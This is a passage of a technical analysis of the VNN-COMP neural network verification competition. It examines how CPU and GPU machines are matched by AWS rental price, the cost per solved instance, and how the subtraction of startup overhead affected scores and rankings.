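| Microsoft HC44rs | $3.22 | 2.52 |
| Microsoft HB120rs_v2 | $3.66 | 3.19 |
| Google n2d-128 | $4.00 | 1.96 |

On Linpack, Microsoft's HB120rs_v2 was about 60% faster than Google's n2d-128 and cost 8% less. Among Google's machines, the n2d-128 cost 39% more than the n2h-80 and was slightly slower. Linpack tests only one kind of work, and a machine's price also covers memory and networking. Still, if CPU machines at similar prices can differ this much, equal prices cannot guarantee equal computing power between a CPU and a GPU.

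The same problem arises within Amazon's price list, which has more than one CPU machine at about three dollars an hour. In 2022 a customer in Virginia could rent a c5.18xlarge for $3.06, the same price as the p3.2xlarge. It had 72 virtual CPUs, compared with 64 on the m5.16xlarge, but only a little over half the memory. The m6i.16xlarge matched the m5.16xlarge in price and number of virtual CPUs, but had a processor from 2021. A verifier that needs many cores and little memory would probably have solved more on either of these than on the m5.16xlarge, so the organisers' choice among machines of equal price also affects the results.

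Rental prices also change slowly as chips age. Amazon introduced the p3.2xlarge in 2017 at $3.06 an hour and still listed it at that price in 2022, when the g5.8xlarge cost less and had a GPU four years newer and four times as many virtual CPUs. Its A10G does about twice as many 32-bit operations per second as the p3.2xlarge's V100, which suits most bound propagation, so the newer machine was better value for most verifiers. The V100 reads its memory 50% faster, though, and is many times faster at 64-bit arithmetic. This may be why MN-BaB, which used 64-bit numbers on some benchmarks, ran on a p3.2xlarge in 2022.

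The difference in age also affects comparisons between CPUs and GPUs. Since 2023, every GPU verifier has used the A10G, from 2021, while nearly every verifier on a CPU machine has used Intel processors from 2017 or 2019. A newer CPU at the same price would narrow the gap somewhat, though a newer GPU might widen it again.

Prices also change with demand. If a boom in AI training doubled the price of GPU machines, the equal-price rule would leave GPU teams with roughly half the hardware, and their scores would fall even though their verifiers had not changed. The drop would matter to someone renting machines that year, but it would not be new evidence about the algorithms. Because the results depend on one company's price list at one time, the reports would be easier to use if they included that list.

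### Which machines the teams choose

The reports list one machine per verifier, so each team picks a machine for all the benchmarks it enters. The numbers of verifiers on each kind were:

| Year | Verifiers | GPU machine | CPU machine | t2.large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 3 | 9 | – |
| 2022 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 | 3 | – |
| 2026 | 13 | 10 | 3 | – |

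From 2023 onwards, every team that used a GPU machine chose the g5.8xlarge over the p3.2xlarge. In 2026, the three verifiers on the m5.16xlarge were nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple.

The move towards GPUs partly reflects the growth of bound propagation, but the change of machines also means that teams give up a much smaller share of the virtual CPUs to get a GPU. In 2021 a team that chose the GPU machine got 8 virtual CPUs instead of 48. With the g5.8xlarge it gets 32 instead of 64. A verifier with half as many cores often solves almost as many instances, since many tasks either finish well within the time limit or wouldn't finish even with twice the cores. A team therefore risks little by choosing the g5.8xlarge, even if its verifier rarely uses the GPU. Scores from the two machines thus compare a GPU and a medium-sized CPU with a larger CPU.

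Some teams on the g5.8xlarge hardly used its GPU. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists NeVer2 on that machine, although the NeVer2 team gave only a CPU as its hardware. According to the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV also ran there, although only one of its methods used the GPU, and that one gave only probabilistic guarantees. NNV had run on the m5.16xlarge the year before, so its team gave up half the virtual CPUs to run one method on a GPU. Counting these entries as GPU verifiers would exaggerate how many methods depend on a GPU.

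PyRAT could use a GPU but ran on the CPU-only m5.16xlarge from 2023 to 2025. Its team said in 2023 that PyRAT accounted for rounding errors only on a CPU, which may have been a reason to avoid the GPU even where the GPU was faster. In 2026 PyRAT moved to the g5.8xlarge.

The advantage of letting teams choose is that no team has to run its verifier on a machine that suits only its rivals. Developers usually know best what their program needs, and in 2022 they could also test it on the competition's machines before the final run, because a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the time. If a team chose well, its score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what its verifier can do on the best machine the rule allows.

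But the same freedom makes it hard to estimate the effect of the hardware. Teams choose a GPU if they expect to gain much from it, and more CPU cores otherwise. If the GPU verifiers score higher on average, the reason may be the GPU, better algorithms or larger teams. An experiment would run each verifier on both machines, but the competition runs it on only one. A change in PyRAT's score after its move in 2026 would not isolate the effect of the GPU either, because its code, the benchmarks and its rivals may also have changed.

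A team's choice of machine can affect whether the organisers accept an answer. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. Since 2026 the organisers have checked each counterexample with fixed versions of the software, but on the CPU of whichever machine the team chose. In rare borderline cases, two teams using different machines could therefore get different verdicts on the same input.

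### Running the competition outside the cloud

In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, the software that installs each verifier, runs it on the benchmarks and collects the results. Laboratories can now run a copy on their own servers. The verifier runs in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs, and goes through the benchmarks in the same order as on AWS. Ladner and colleagues give cost as the main reason. More developers now enter more benchmarks, and testing on their own servers lets them find faults without using up the competition's budget. They add that the platform would make it easier to leave AWS.

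At three dollars an hour, with a limit of six hours per benchmark, one verifier could use up to $216 of computing on the 12 benchmarks of 2022 and up to $432 on the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026. If every verifier entered every benchmark and used all its time, a single complete run would have cost roughly $2,400 in 2022 and $5,600 in 2026. The final runs should cost less, because verifiers skip benchmarks and solve many instances early. But test runs and the extended track add to the cost, and a team fixing faults may need many test runs.

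Local testing can show that a verifier installs properly, reads the files and returns answers in the right format. It is less useful for predicting which instances the verifier will solve in time, because the laboratory's server may be much faster or slower than the rented machine. Local testing also requires a server, and Ladner and colleagues ask developers without one to get in touch. This may help entrants such as Agate's developer, who entered in 2026 without any affiliation.

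A competition can also adopt local testing and still run in the cloud. The annual contest for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, rebuilt its software for 2026. According to SAT Competition's *Parallel and Cloud Track Submissions*, entrants first test in Docker containers on their own machines, but the parallel and cloud tracks still run on AWS.

If VNN-COMP did leave AWS, its machines would no longer have a market price per hour, and the organisers would need another way to match them. They could calculate an hourly cost from the purchase price, but the result would depend heavily on their assumptions. A $20,000 server that runs constantly for four years costs about $0.57 an hour before electricity and staff. If it is busy only a quarter of the time, it costs about $2.28 per hour of use. A GPU server and a CPU server with the same purchase price could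 also have very different electricity bills.

A simpler option would be to run every verifier on one server with both a GPU and many CPU cores. This would end the arguments over prices and remove the teams' choice of machine, which would make differences between scores easier to interpret. But the relative speed of the GPU and CPU would then depend on which server the organisers owned. A fast GPU with few cores would repeat the problem that ERAN's team described in 2021, while an old GPU with many cores would favour constraint solvers. Verifiers that used only the CPU would also leave the expensive GPU idle, and the scores would not reflect that cost.

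The organisers could also keep the present proportions on one large server by using Docker to limit a container's cores and memory. The server could offer either 64 virtual CPUs, or 32 and a GPU. But the ratio would still come from Amazon's prices, and someone would have to decide when to update it. Outsiders can now check a result by renting the competition's exact machine for as long as Amazon offers it, and they would lose that ability.

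A laboratory with a suitable server could use the published platform to make the comparison that the competition lacks. It could run the same version of α,β-CROWN or PyRAT on the same benchmarks, once with the GPU and once with twice the CPU cores. Because the version and the team would stay the same, the difference in results would show how much that verifier gains from a GPU in place of the extra cores.

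## What a solved instance costs

Two machines with the same hourly rental price can differ greatly in cost per solved instance, because one may solve many more instances in an hour. The cost per solved instance depends on how long each run takes and how many runs the machine handles at once.

### Counting in dollars

If a machine costs p dollars per hour and a run takes t hours of wall-clock time, the run costs p × t dollars. For example, a 60-second run on a $3-per-hour machine costs 5 cents. Halving the hourly price saves as much as halving the run time.

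The user also pays for runs that end without an answer. If all the runs on a benchmark take T hours in total, at p dollars per hour, and the verifier solves n instances, each solved instance costs p × T / n dollars. The number of solved instances per dollar, n / (p × T), is the reciprocal and ranks verifiers in the same order.

Failed runs can account for a large part of the cost. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in a benchmark of deliberately difficult image classifiers, where the time limits average 360 seconds. If the other 22 runs took 360 seconds each, they used 2.2 hours. At the g5.8xlarge's hourly price of $2.45, that comes to $5.39, which adds 14 cents to the cost of each solved instance.

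Counting solved instances per dollar therefore favours a verifier that stops early. SuperSimple, for example, never splits an instance and returns "unknown" when its quick methods fail. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 instances in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. SuperSimple may well have solved more per dollar, but that doesn't help someone who needs an answer on a harder instance, so the measure is useful only alongside the number solved.

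Even if α,β-CROWN had used all 132.2 hours that the regular track's time limits allowed in 2026, each solved instance would have cost about 10 cents on a g5.8xlarge, not counting startup. The sponsors, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing, and teams earned no points for speed, so they had little reason to save computing time.

A third measure gives each instance a fixed budget instead of a fixed time. With b dollars per instance, a verifier may run for b / p hours on a machine that costs p dollars per hour. The 116 seconds allowed for an ACAS Xu instance cost 9.9 cents on the m5.16xlarge, which would pay for more than an hour on a t2.large at its 2022 price. A fixed budget favors programs that need little hardware. It also allows very slow answers, so users with a deadline would still need a time limit.

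### The break-even rule

Suppose a CPU verifier and a GPU verifier both solve an instance, in times t_C and t_G, on machines with hourly prices p_C and p_G. The GPU is cheaper when

p_G × t_G < p_C × t_C.

Dividing both sides by p_C × t_G gives

t_C / t_G > p_G / p_C.

A GPU verifier costs less per solved instance when its speedup exceeds the ratio of the GPU machine's hourly price to the CPU machine's. If the GPU machine costs four times as much per hour, the verifier has to be more than four times as fast. The g5.8xlarge, which has a GPU, costs only 0.8 times as much per hour as the m5.16xlarge, so the GPU verifier would be cheaper even if it took 20% longer.

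The speedup for a whole benchmark should be the ratio of the total times, because averaging the speedups of individual instances can give the wrong answer. For example, if a CPU verifier takes 10 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, and a GPU verifier takes 1 second and 900, the speedups are 10 and 1.1, which average about 5.6. But the totals are 1,010 and 901 seconds, so the overall speedup is only 1.12. If the GPU machine costs twice as much per hour, running the GPU verifier on both instances costs almost 80% more.

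### Running instances side by side

So far each machine has run one instance at a time, as in VNN-COMP. This can leave most of a large CPU machine idle. In another invented example, both machines cost $3 an hour. A CPU verifier that can use only one core takes 60 seconds per instance, and a GPU verifier takes 5. The CPU machine has 32 cores, and for now its parallel runs are assumed not to slow each other down.

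| Way of running | Instances per hour | Cost per instance |
|---|---|---|
| CPU verifier, one at a time | 60 | 5 cents |
| GPU verifier, one at a time | 720 | 0.42 cents |
| CPU verifier, 32 at a time | 1,920 | 0.16 cents |

When instances run one at a time, the GPU verifier costs one-twelfth as much per solved instance as the CPU verifier, but the CPU verifier's cost then includes 31 idle cores. When all 32 cores are busy, the CPU verifier costs less than half as much as the GPU verifier, although each of its runs still takes 60 seconds.

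The break-even rule needs one more factor to cover this. If k runs go side by side and each takes s times as long as it would alone, the CPU machine's output rises by a factor of k / s. The GPU then pays when

t_C / t_G > (p_G / p_C) × (k / s).

In the example the speedup is 12 and the right side is 32, so the GPU does not pay.

The same rule applies roughly to the experiments in which Xu and colleagues compared their GPU verifier with BaBSR on one CPU core. One of the 32 physical cores of an m5.16xlarge costs about 9.6 cents an hour, so a g5.8xlarge running one instance at a time has to be about 26 times as fast as one core to break even. The average times imply speedups of about 44 on the easy Base tasks, 32 on the medium ones and 35 on Deep, all above that threshold. The speedups are only about 5 on the hard Base tasks and 9 on Wide, so BaBSR might have been cheaper there. This conclusion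 is weak because the experiments used a different processor and GPU, and because the one-hour limit probably cut off many BaBSR runs, which lowers its average times.

Side-by-side runs usually slow one another because the cores share the connection to memory. In the invented example, the two machines tie when each CPU run takes 160 seconds instead of 60. A program that works mostly on small amounts of data is unlikely to slow down that much, but one that reads large matrices from memory might. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) describes the common precaution of giving each run its own cores. This stops runs from competing for a core but not for memory.

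Memory can also limit how many runs fit on a machine. An m5.16xlarge has 256 gigabytes, or 8 for each of 32 runs. If each run needed 15 gigabytes, only 17 would fit, and the machine would solve 1,020 instances an hour, still more than the GPU machine's 720.

Some CPU verifiers use every core to solve a single instance. If the hypothetical CPU verifier could divide one instance among 32 cores and finish in 5 seconds, it would solve 720 instances an hour, exactly as many as the GPU verifier. Running 32 single-threaded copies would solve more, 1,920 an hour, because dividing an instance uses 32 times the cores for only 12 times the speed. A user with many instances would therefore solve more per hour by running separate copies, provided they fit in memory.

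If the network is small enough to leave most of the GPU idle, three runs might share the GPU with little slowdown. Together they would solve up to 2,160 instances an hour at 0.14 cents each, making the GPU cheaper per instance than the CPU again. Three runs that each need 8 gigabytes would use all of the A10G's memory. A verifier could also fill the GPU by combining subproblems from several instances in one batch, and Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

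The GPU machine's spare CPU cores can also run a verifier. The g5.8xlarge has 16 cores, and if 15 of them ran the hypothetical CPU verifier, they would add as many as 900 instances an hour. A cost comparison should therefore use both machines as fully as their verifiers allow.

### One answer soon or many answers per hour

In the example, the GPU verifier gives one answer in 5 seconds instead of 60, but the full CPU machine gives more answers per hour. A single running time does not distinguish these two quantities.

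An engineer who checks a network before deciding on the next change needs each result quickly, as does a training program that uses the verifier's last result to adjust the network. In both cases, separate instances cannot fill 32 cores because the next instance does not exist until the last one is finished. Comparing verifiers one run at a time is therefore right for these uses.

Someone who checks a finished network on a large set of inputs needs many answers per hour. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen describes one such job, in which he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. Running these timeouts one at a time on a g5.8xlarge would take 832 hours, or about five weeks, and cost about $2,040. Splitting them across 35 machines would cut the time to about a day for the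 same money. A user with thousands of independent tasks can shorten the wait by renting more machines, so they should choose a verifier by cost per solved instance.

More machines help with a single hard instance only if the verifier can divide it among them. Runs with up to 1,000 workers showed that Marabou can do this, but any worker that waits or repeats work adds to the cost.

DAWNBench, the Stanford contest that ranked entries by training cost, measured time and cost separately. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) lists four measures: the time and cost of training a network, the delay before a trained network answers one query, and the average cost of an answer. It also reports that entries spread over many processors could spend more than half their time on communication. Such an entry can finish first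 without being the cheapest, because the user pays for the communication time on every processor.

VNN-COMP has no equivalent of the cost measures. Verifiers there run one instance at a time, so its score is more useful to the engineer than to someone with 60,000 tasks.

### Why CPU time does not carry over to a GPU

Researchers who verify ordinary software usually measure CPU time, which adds up the time each core spends on a program. In SV-COMP, the main competition in that field, each verifier gets four processing units and 15 minutes of CPU time per task (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). A verifier that keeps all four units busy therefore has to finish in 3 minutes and 45 seconds. When two verifiers have the same score, the one that used less CPU time on the tasks it solved ranks higher.

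Under this rule, a verifier gains no advantage from finishing sooner only because it uses more cores, so the measure approximates how much processor time a run takes up on a machine shared with other runs. The rule works at SV-COMP partly because all 168 computers in the cluster have the same processor. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar rule to neural networks written as C programs, with two cores and 900 seconds of CPU time per task. All six verifiers tested were general software verifiers.

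The rule would change the results at VNN-COMP a great deal. A verifier that keeps all 64 virtual CPUs of the m5.16xlarge busy for the 116 seconds of an ACAS Xu instance uses more than two hours of CPU time. A GPU verifier could run just as long and use almost none, because CPU time leaves out the work done on the GPU. CPU time might also differ between programs that do the same work on the GPU. While the GPU calculates, the CPU thread that started the work may sleep, which uses almost no CPU time, or it may keep checking whether the result is ready, which brings CPU time close to the full running time.

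Counting GPU time separately would solve only part of the problem, because a GPU can be busy for a second while using a small fraction of its arithmetic units. A combined score would also need a rate for converting GPU seconds into CPU-core seconds. Rental prices provide one, which is a good reason to measure cost in dollars when the hardware is mixed.

Even among CPU programs, CPU time is an imperfect guide to the resources a run uses. In *CPU Energy Meter*, Beyer and Wendler (2020) found that runs of the software verifier CBMC on identical computers used between 2 and 15 kilojoules of energy when they stopped near the 900-second CPU time limit.

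### What the rental price leaves out

Software licences can cost more than the machine. According to their teams, the seven highest-ranked verifiers in the 2026 regular track all need a licence for at least some benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use Gurobi, while NNV and CORA run in MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research. The highest-ranked verifier without such a requirement was n2v, a Python successor to NNV from the same university. It came eighth, scoring 984.5 to NNV's 1,149.5.

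A flat-fee licence costs small users the most per instance. A hypothetical licence of $10,000 a year adds 1 cent per instance for a company that checks a million instances a year, which is six times the computing cost per instance on the full CPU machine above. For a company that checks 10,000, it adds a dollar. Licences may also limit how many copies can run at once, which would reduce the savings from running instances in parallel. Licence fees do not clearly favour either kind of hardware, since several of the GPU verifiers also call Gurobi. However, a MILP verifier always needs a solver, whereas α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for certain benchmarks.

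The break-even rule also gives a different result for machines the user already owns. The purchase money is spent, so an extra hour on an otherwise idle server costs little more than its electricity. Suppose a CPU server draws 400 watts, a GPU server draws 800, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The servers then cost 8 and 16 cents an hour to run, so the GPU server has to be more than twice as fast to save money. If the user still has to buy the GPU server, its purchase price counts as well.

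Some users cannot get a suitable GPU at any price. For example, a company may not allow a confidential network to leave its own computers, and those computers may have no GPU. SuperSimple's developer entered it partly to show how much people without specialised verifiers or large computing facilities can already prove. For these users, the number of instances a verifier solves on an ordinary CPU matters more than the price of a rented GPU.

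### Scoring by money or energy

DAWNBench shows how hard it is to interpret changes in a dollar score over time. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the cost of training an image classifier to the contest's target fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The arithmetic needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of only about 10. The rest of the saving came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. A falling cost per solved instance at VNN-COMP would likewise help users, but it would not show how much the methods had improved.

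*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) treats DAWNBench as out of date after March 2020 and recommends MLPerf, a later set of benchmarks, instead. MLPerf's designers decided against a single measure of cost because, as *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains, neither price nor power has a common definition for rented machines, purchased machines and hardware not yet on sale. For cloud entries, they calculated a measure of size from the number of processors, the memory, and the number and type of accelerators such as GPUs. This measure closely followed rental cost at three large cloud providers. VNN-COMP could use a similar measure if it left AWS, but it would still need cloud prices to set the weights.

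In 2019, the software verification competition SV-COMP published a "green" ranking that divided the energy each verifier's CPU used by its score. Beyer and Wendler report that the best verifier used 64 joules per point and the lowest-ranked used 4,200. None of the top three in this ranking was among the top three in the main category for C programs. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, even 4,200 joules cost only about a fortieth of a cent, so a ranking by energy could look quite different from one by rental cost.

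Measuring energy this way at VNN-COMP would be difficult. The program that SV-COMP used reads energy counters inside Intel processors and does not work in a virtual machine, which is what a rented computer usually is. It also measures only the CPU side. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) lists tools that combine these counters with NVIDIA's own readings for the GPU, but some of them assume a fixed wattage for processors they do not recognise. Measuring can also slow the program being measured. In tests reported in *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), one calculation took up to 46.8% longer with a monitoring tool that sampled 1,000 times a second, although other tools added very little time.

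No neural network verification paper appears to report energy use, though one may exist. Dollar figures would be much easier to produce. VNN-COMP already publishes result files for every verifier, and Amazon's prices are public, so the organisers could add the cost per solved instance for runs made one at a time. Measuring the cost per solved instance when each machine is filled with parallel runs would require new experiments.

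## Whether startup and model-loading time should count

At VNN-COMP, verifiers that use a GPU have usually taken between three and eight seconds to start up. This delay matters little for an instance that takes ten minutes but a great deal for one that takes half a second. The organisers therefore subtract startup time from the results, and in 2021 the way they did this affected the ranking.

### From the preparation script to the result file

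Each team's installation script sets up the verifier and, since 2022, has also had to obtain any licences it needs. For each instance, the evaluation software then runs a preparation script and an execution script, which starts the verifier on one network and one property with a given time limit. The verifier outputs its answer, and the software records the answer and the running time in a results file.

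The published rules do not specify exactly when the clock starts. The measured time must include program startup, because some verifiers take several seconds even on a trivial network. It presumably excludes the preparation script, since otherwise there would be little reason to keep the two scripts separate.

Before verification begins, a verifier written in Python, as many are, imports its libraries, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are large. A GPU verifier then acquires the GPU, which means the driver reserves memory on it and loads the routines that will run there. Bak and colleagues write that importing TensorFlow and acquiring the GPU can take about 5 seconds.

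Next, the verifier reads the network from a file in ONNX, the competition's standard format, and converts it to its own representation. For a bound propagation verifier this may be a PyTorch model, and for a MILP verifier it is a list of variables and constraints. It also has to read the property file.

Some programs must also compile code. Julia compiles each function when a program first calls it, which may be why NV.jl, a verifier written in Julia, took 20.9 seconds to start in 2021. A verifier that uses a commercial solver may also have to check the solver's licence before running it.

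### Subtracting the shortest run

The organisers estimate a verifier's startup overhead from its own running times. They add some trivial networks to the benchmarks, find the verifier's shortest run on any instance, and treat that as the overhead:

corrected time = measured time − shortest measured time on any instance.

If a verifier takes 6 seconds on a trivial network and 20 seconds on a real one, its corrected time for the real one is 14 seconds. With trivial networks included, at least one run contains almost no verification.

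The competition's reports give these overheads, in seconds, for three verifiers:

| Verifier | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| CORA | – | – | – | 10.9 | 1.0 |

The difference in startup time between nnenum, on a CPU machine, and α,β-CROWN, on a GPU machine, has stayed at about five seconds for five years. Slow startup can also have causes other than a GPU. In 2021 the three GPU verifiers took 5.1 to 7.1 seconds, compared with a median of 2.2 seconds for CPU verifiers, but the two slowest verifiers, NV.jl and RPM (52.2 seconds), both ran on CPUs.

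ERAN gives a better estimate of the startup time that using a GPU adds, because the same program ran both with and without one that year. It took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU and 3.7 seconds without it, a difference of 3.4 seconds.

### When seconds earned points

In 2021 and 2022, startup and model-loading time could change a verifier's score. A correct answer earned 10 points, with 2 more for the fastest verifier on an instance and 1 more for the second fastest. The organisers counted any corrected time below 1 second as 1 second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several verifiers could share the bonus for the fastest time.

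Bak and colleagues illustrate this with one ACAS Xu instance. nnenum took 6.4 seconds after correction and earned 12 points, while Venus took 10.5 seconds and earned 11. α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds and earned 10. Its overhead of about 6 seconds made no difference, because it would have finished well behind the other two with or without it.

On easy instances the correction could decide who got the bonus. One 2022 benchmark consisted of small control networks with at most 512 neurons. The times that Müller and colleagues list for it appear to be corrected ones, because nnenum, which needs 0.9 seconds to start, has many times below 0.01 seconds. The next table takes one instance from this benchmark and adds each verifier's overhead back to its time, in seconds:

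| Verifier | Machine | Corrected time | Overhead | Time with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | GPU | 0.11 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| nnenum | CPU | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 0.38 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0.49 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Marabou | CPU | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

After correction, all five verifiers' times were below 1 second, so they tied for fastest and each earned the 2 bonus points. Without the correction, nnenum and Marabou would have shared the bonus, and the three GPU verifiers would have received none of it.

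The same thing happened throughout this benchmark. α,β-CROWN was fastest or tied for fastest on all 296 instances, and Marabou on 278. The correction therefore helped the GPU verifiers considerably on easy instances. Whether that was fair depends on whether startup time should count at all.

### How 3.4 seconds affected third place

The organisers' formula subtracted too little startup time from ERAN's GPU runs. ERAN used only the CPU on two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and the one its own team had proposed, and the GPU on all the others. Because its shortest run was in CPU mode, the formula subtracted 3.7 seconds from every run, which left 3.4 seconds of startup in each GPU run's corrected time.

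ERAN therefore could not tie for the fastest time on an easy instance, because its rivals could reach the 1-second floor while ERAN took at least 3.4 seconds on the GPU, however quickly it proved the property. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the method unintentionally penalised the GPU mode, so they published a second ranking that subtracted the overhead of whichever mode ERAN had used.

| Verifier | Score with one overhead | Score with separate overheads |
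|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 |
| OVAL | 582.0 | 581.8 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |

ERAN gained 62.3 points out of a possible 800, although its answers were the same. Nearly all of this gain probably came from the time bonus. In the second ranking, ERAN was fastest or tied for fastest on 51 of the 52 instances it solved in the Marabou team's benchmark, 56 of 58 in a benchmark of networks with pooling layers, and 47 of 56 in a benchmark of handwritten digits. It also had the fastest time on 36 instances in a fourth benchmark and 3 in a fifth. Each bonus was 2 points, and together they were worth about 60 points after the usual scaling by the best verifier's score.

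The organisers awarded third place to both OVAL and ERAN, partly because the order depended on how they handled startup overhead. OVAL led by just 0.9 points with one overhead for both modes, but ERAN led by more than 60 with separate overheads. Verifiers also did not yet have to supply counterexamples in 2021, so when two of them disagreed, the organisers could not always tell which was wrong. They considered going by majority vote, or counting an answer as wrong only if a single verifier disagreed with all the others. The choice between these two rules could reverse OVAL's 0.9-point lead.

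Bak and colleagues suggested that overhead could be measured better, but the 2022 rules still describe a single minimum for each verifier, and the time bonus still applied. MN-BaB, which came second that year, also used different modes for different benchmarks. It ran bound propagation on the GPU but could also use Gurobi to solve an entire task as a mixed-integer program. If one mode started faster than another, MN-BaB had the same problem as ERAN, but this is unlikely to have changed its rank because it finished 125 points ahead of third place.

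### What startup does to a time limit

The time bonus ended in 2023. From that year, according to Brix and colleagues, the organisers used the overhead only to adjust the time limits, and Ladner and colleagues describe the same rule for 2026. If the limit is L and the verifier's overhead is o, a run that takes t seconds counts when

t − o ≤ L, which is the same as t ≤ L + o.

A verifier that needs 6 seconds to start effectively gets 6 more seconds, so the organisers have to let it run that long past the stated limit.

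The adjustment matters most when time limits are short, as they are when many instances share the six hours allowed per benchmark. SafeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each.

Without the adjustment, a verifier that takes 6 seconds to start would have only 14 of the 20 seconds allowed for each safeNLP instance. nnenum would have about 19 seconds, and CORA, with its 2025 overhead, would have about 9. On ACAS Xu, 6 seconds is only about 5% of the limit, and on a benchmark with a 12-minute limit it is less than 1%.

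A verifier that lost 30% of the time would lose far fewer than 30% of its solved instances, because it would lose only those it now solves in 14 to 20 seconds, and most easy instances finish much sooner. If a verifier lost one in twenty of the instances it solves on safeNLP, its final score would fall by at most 5 points out of 2,400. Startup time has therefore mattered much less to the ranking since 2023 than it did under the time bonus.

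The extra startup time still costs money. Starting a verifier 1,080 times at 6 seconds each takes 1.8 hours, which would cost about $4.40 on a g5.8xlarge at its 2022 price.

### What the correction misses

A trivial network takes almost no time to load, so the correction removes the time for importing libraries and acquiring the GPU but not the time for loading a large network. VGGNet16, an image classifier that the competition used in 2022, has 138 million parameters, which take up about 550 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Reading them from a disk at 250 megabytes per second would take more than 2 seconds, and the verifier must then convert the network and copy it to the GPU.

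The 2022 results may contain an example of this. α,β-CROWN solved 15 VGGNet16 instances, seven of them in between 7.2 and 7.9 seconds, and its next fastest time was 14.3 seconds. Such similar times suggest a fixed overhead that the measurements on trivial networks missed, which may include loading the network and computing a first set of bounds. Loading alone need not take that long, however, because MN-BaB solved two of the same instances in under 2 seconds after correction. The published times do not separate loading from verification, so they do not show how much of the 7 seconds went to each.

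File size can also depend more on the format than on the network. A 2021 benchmark of networks for looking up database entries included files of 336.5 megabytes that shrank to less than 1 megabyte when compressed. The networks were sparse, but ONNX could not store sparse matrices directly, so the files stored every zero. A verifier had to read all these zeros before it could start verifying a property with one input and one output.

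Using the shortest run causes a second problem, because startup times vary. Suppose a verifier usually starts in 6 seconds, but takes 5 on its best run and occasionally 9 when the libraries are no longer in memory. Subtracting 5 seconds leaves 1 second of startup in a typical run and 4 in a slow one. This also made it hard to award a bonus for the fastest time fairly. The 1-second floor hides only small variations. The median of many runs on trivial networks would represent typical startup better, although subtracting it would sometimes remove too much.

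If preparation time isn't counted, a team can also reduce its measured time by moving work into the preparation script. The script could convert the network to another format or compile code in advance. Reading the network file could also help, because the operating system often keeps a copy in memory, which the verifier can then read much faster. The script might also leave a program running in the background with its libraries loaded and the GPU ready.

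A team should gain almost nothing by moving ordinary startup into preparation, because the correction already removes that time. But the correction does not remove the time spent loading a large network, so a team that loads the network during preparation has more of the time limit left for verification than one that loads it afterwards.

CORA's overhead fell from 10.9 seconds in 2025 to 1.0 second in 2026. CORA runs in MATLAB, which takes a while to start, so its team may have moved that step into preparation, made the program itself start faster, or both. A faster start would help users, but moving the step into preparation might leave them waiting just as long. The overhead figures alone don't show which change was made.

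Finally, the correction gives developers little reason to make their verifiers start faster. In 2021, RPM's overhead was 52.2 seconds. Under the current rule, a verifier with that overhead would have 168 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance instead of 116, with no loss in score.

### The case for and against counting startup

The main argument for counting startup is that users have to wait for it. An engineer who restarts the verifier to check one small network after each change would have waited about 7 seconds for α,β-CROWN and about 1 second for nnenum on the control network in the earlier example. nnenum is faster for this engineer, but the corrected times don't show this. Users also pay for startup when they rent the machine by the second or the hour.

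Müller and colleagues give the main argument against counting startup time. They write that users typically check many instances without closing the verifier, so it starts only once. The competition restarts the verifier for every instance, which makes startup look much more important than it would be in such use. Startup time also depends largely on libraries that the verifier's developers did not write, and it does not show how well a verification algorithm works.

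Both arguments are right for some users, and a short calculation shows where one gives way to the other. Suppose a GPU verifier takes o_G seconds to start and t_G seconds per instance, and a CPU verifier takes o_C and t_C. If each starts once and then checks n instances in turn, the GPU verifier finishes first when

o_G + n × t_G < o_C + n × t_C.

If the GPU verifier starts more slowly but takes less time per instance, this becomes

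n > (o_G − o_C) / (t_C − t_G).

For example, if the GPU verifier takes 6 seconds to start and 0.5 seconds per instance, and the CPU verifier takes 1 second to start and 1.5 seconds per instance, their total times are equal for 5 instances, and the GPU verifier is faster for any larger number. For 1,000 instances, the GPU verifier takes 506 seconds and the CPU verifier 1,501, so startup time barely affects the comparison. But if the instances are so easy that the GPU verifier is only 0.01 seconds faster on each, it needs more than 500 instances to make up for its slower start.

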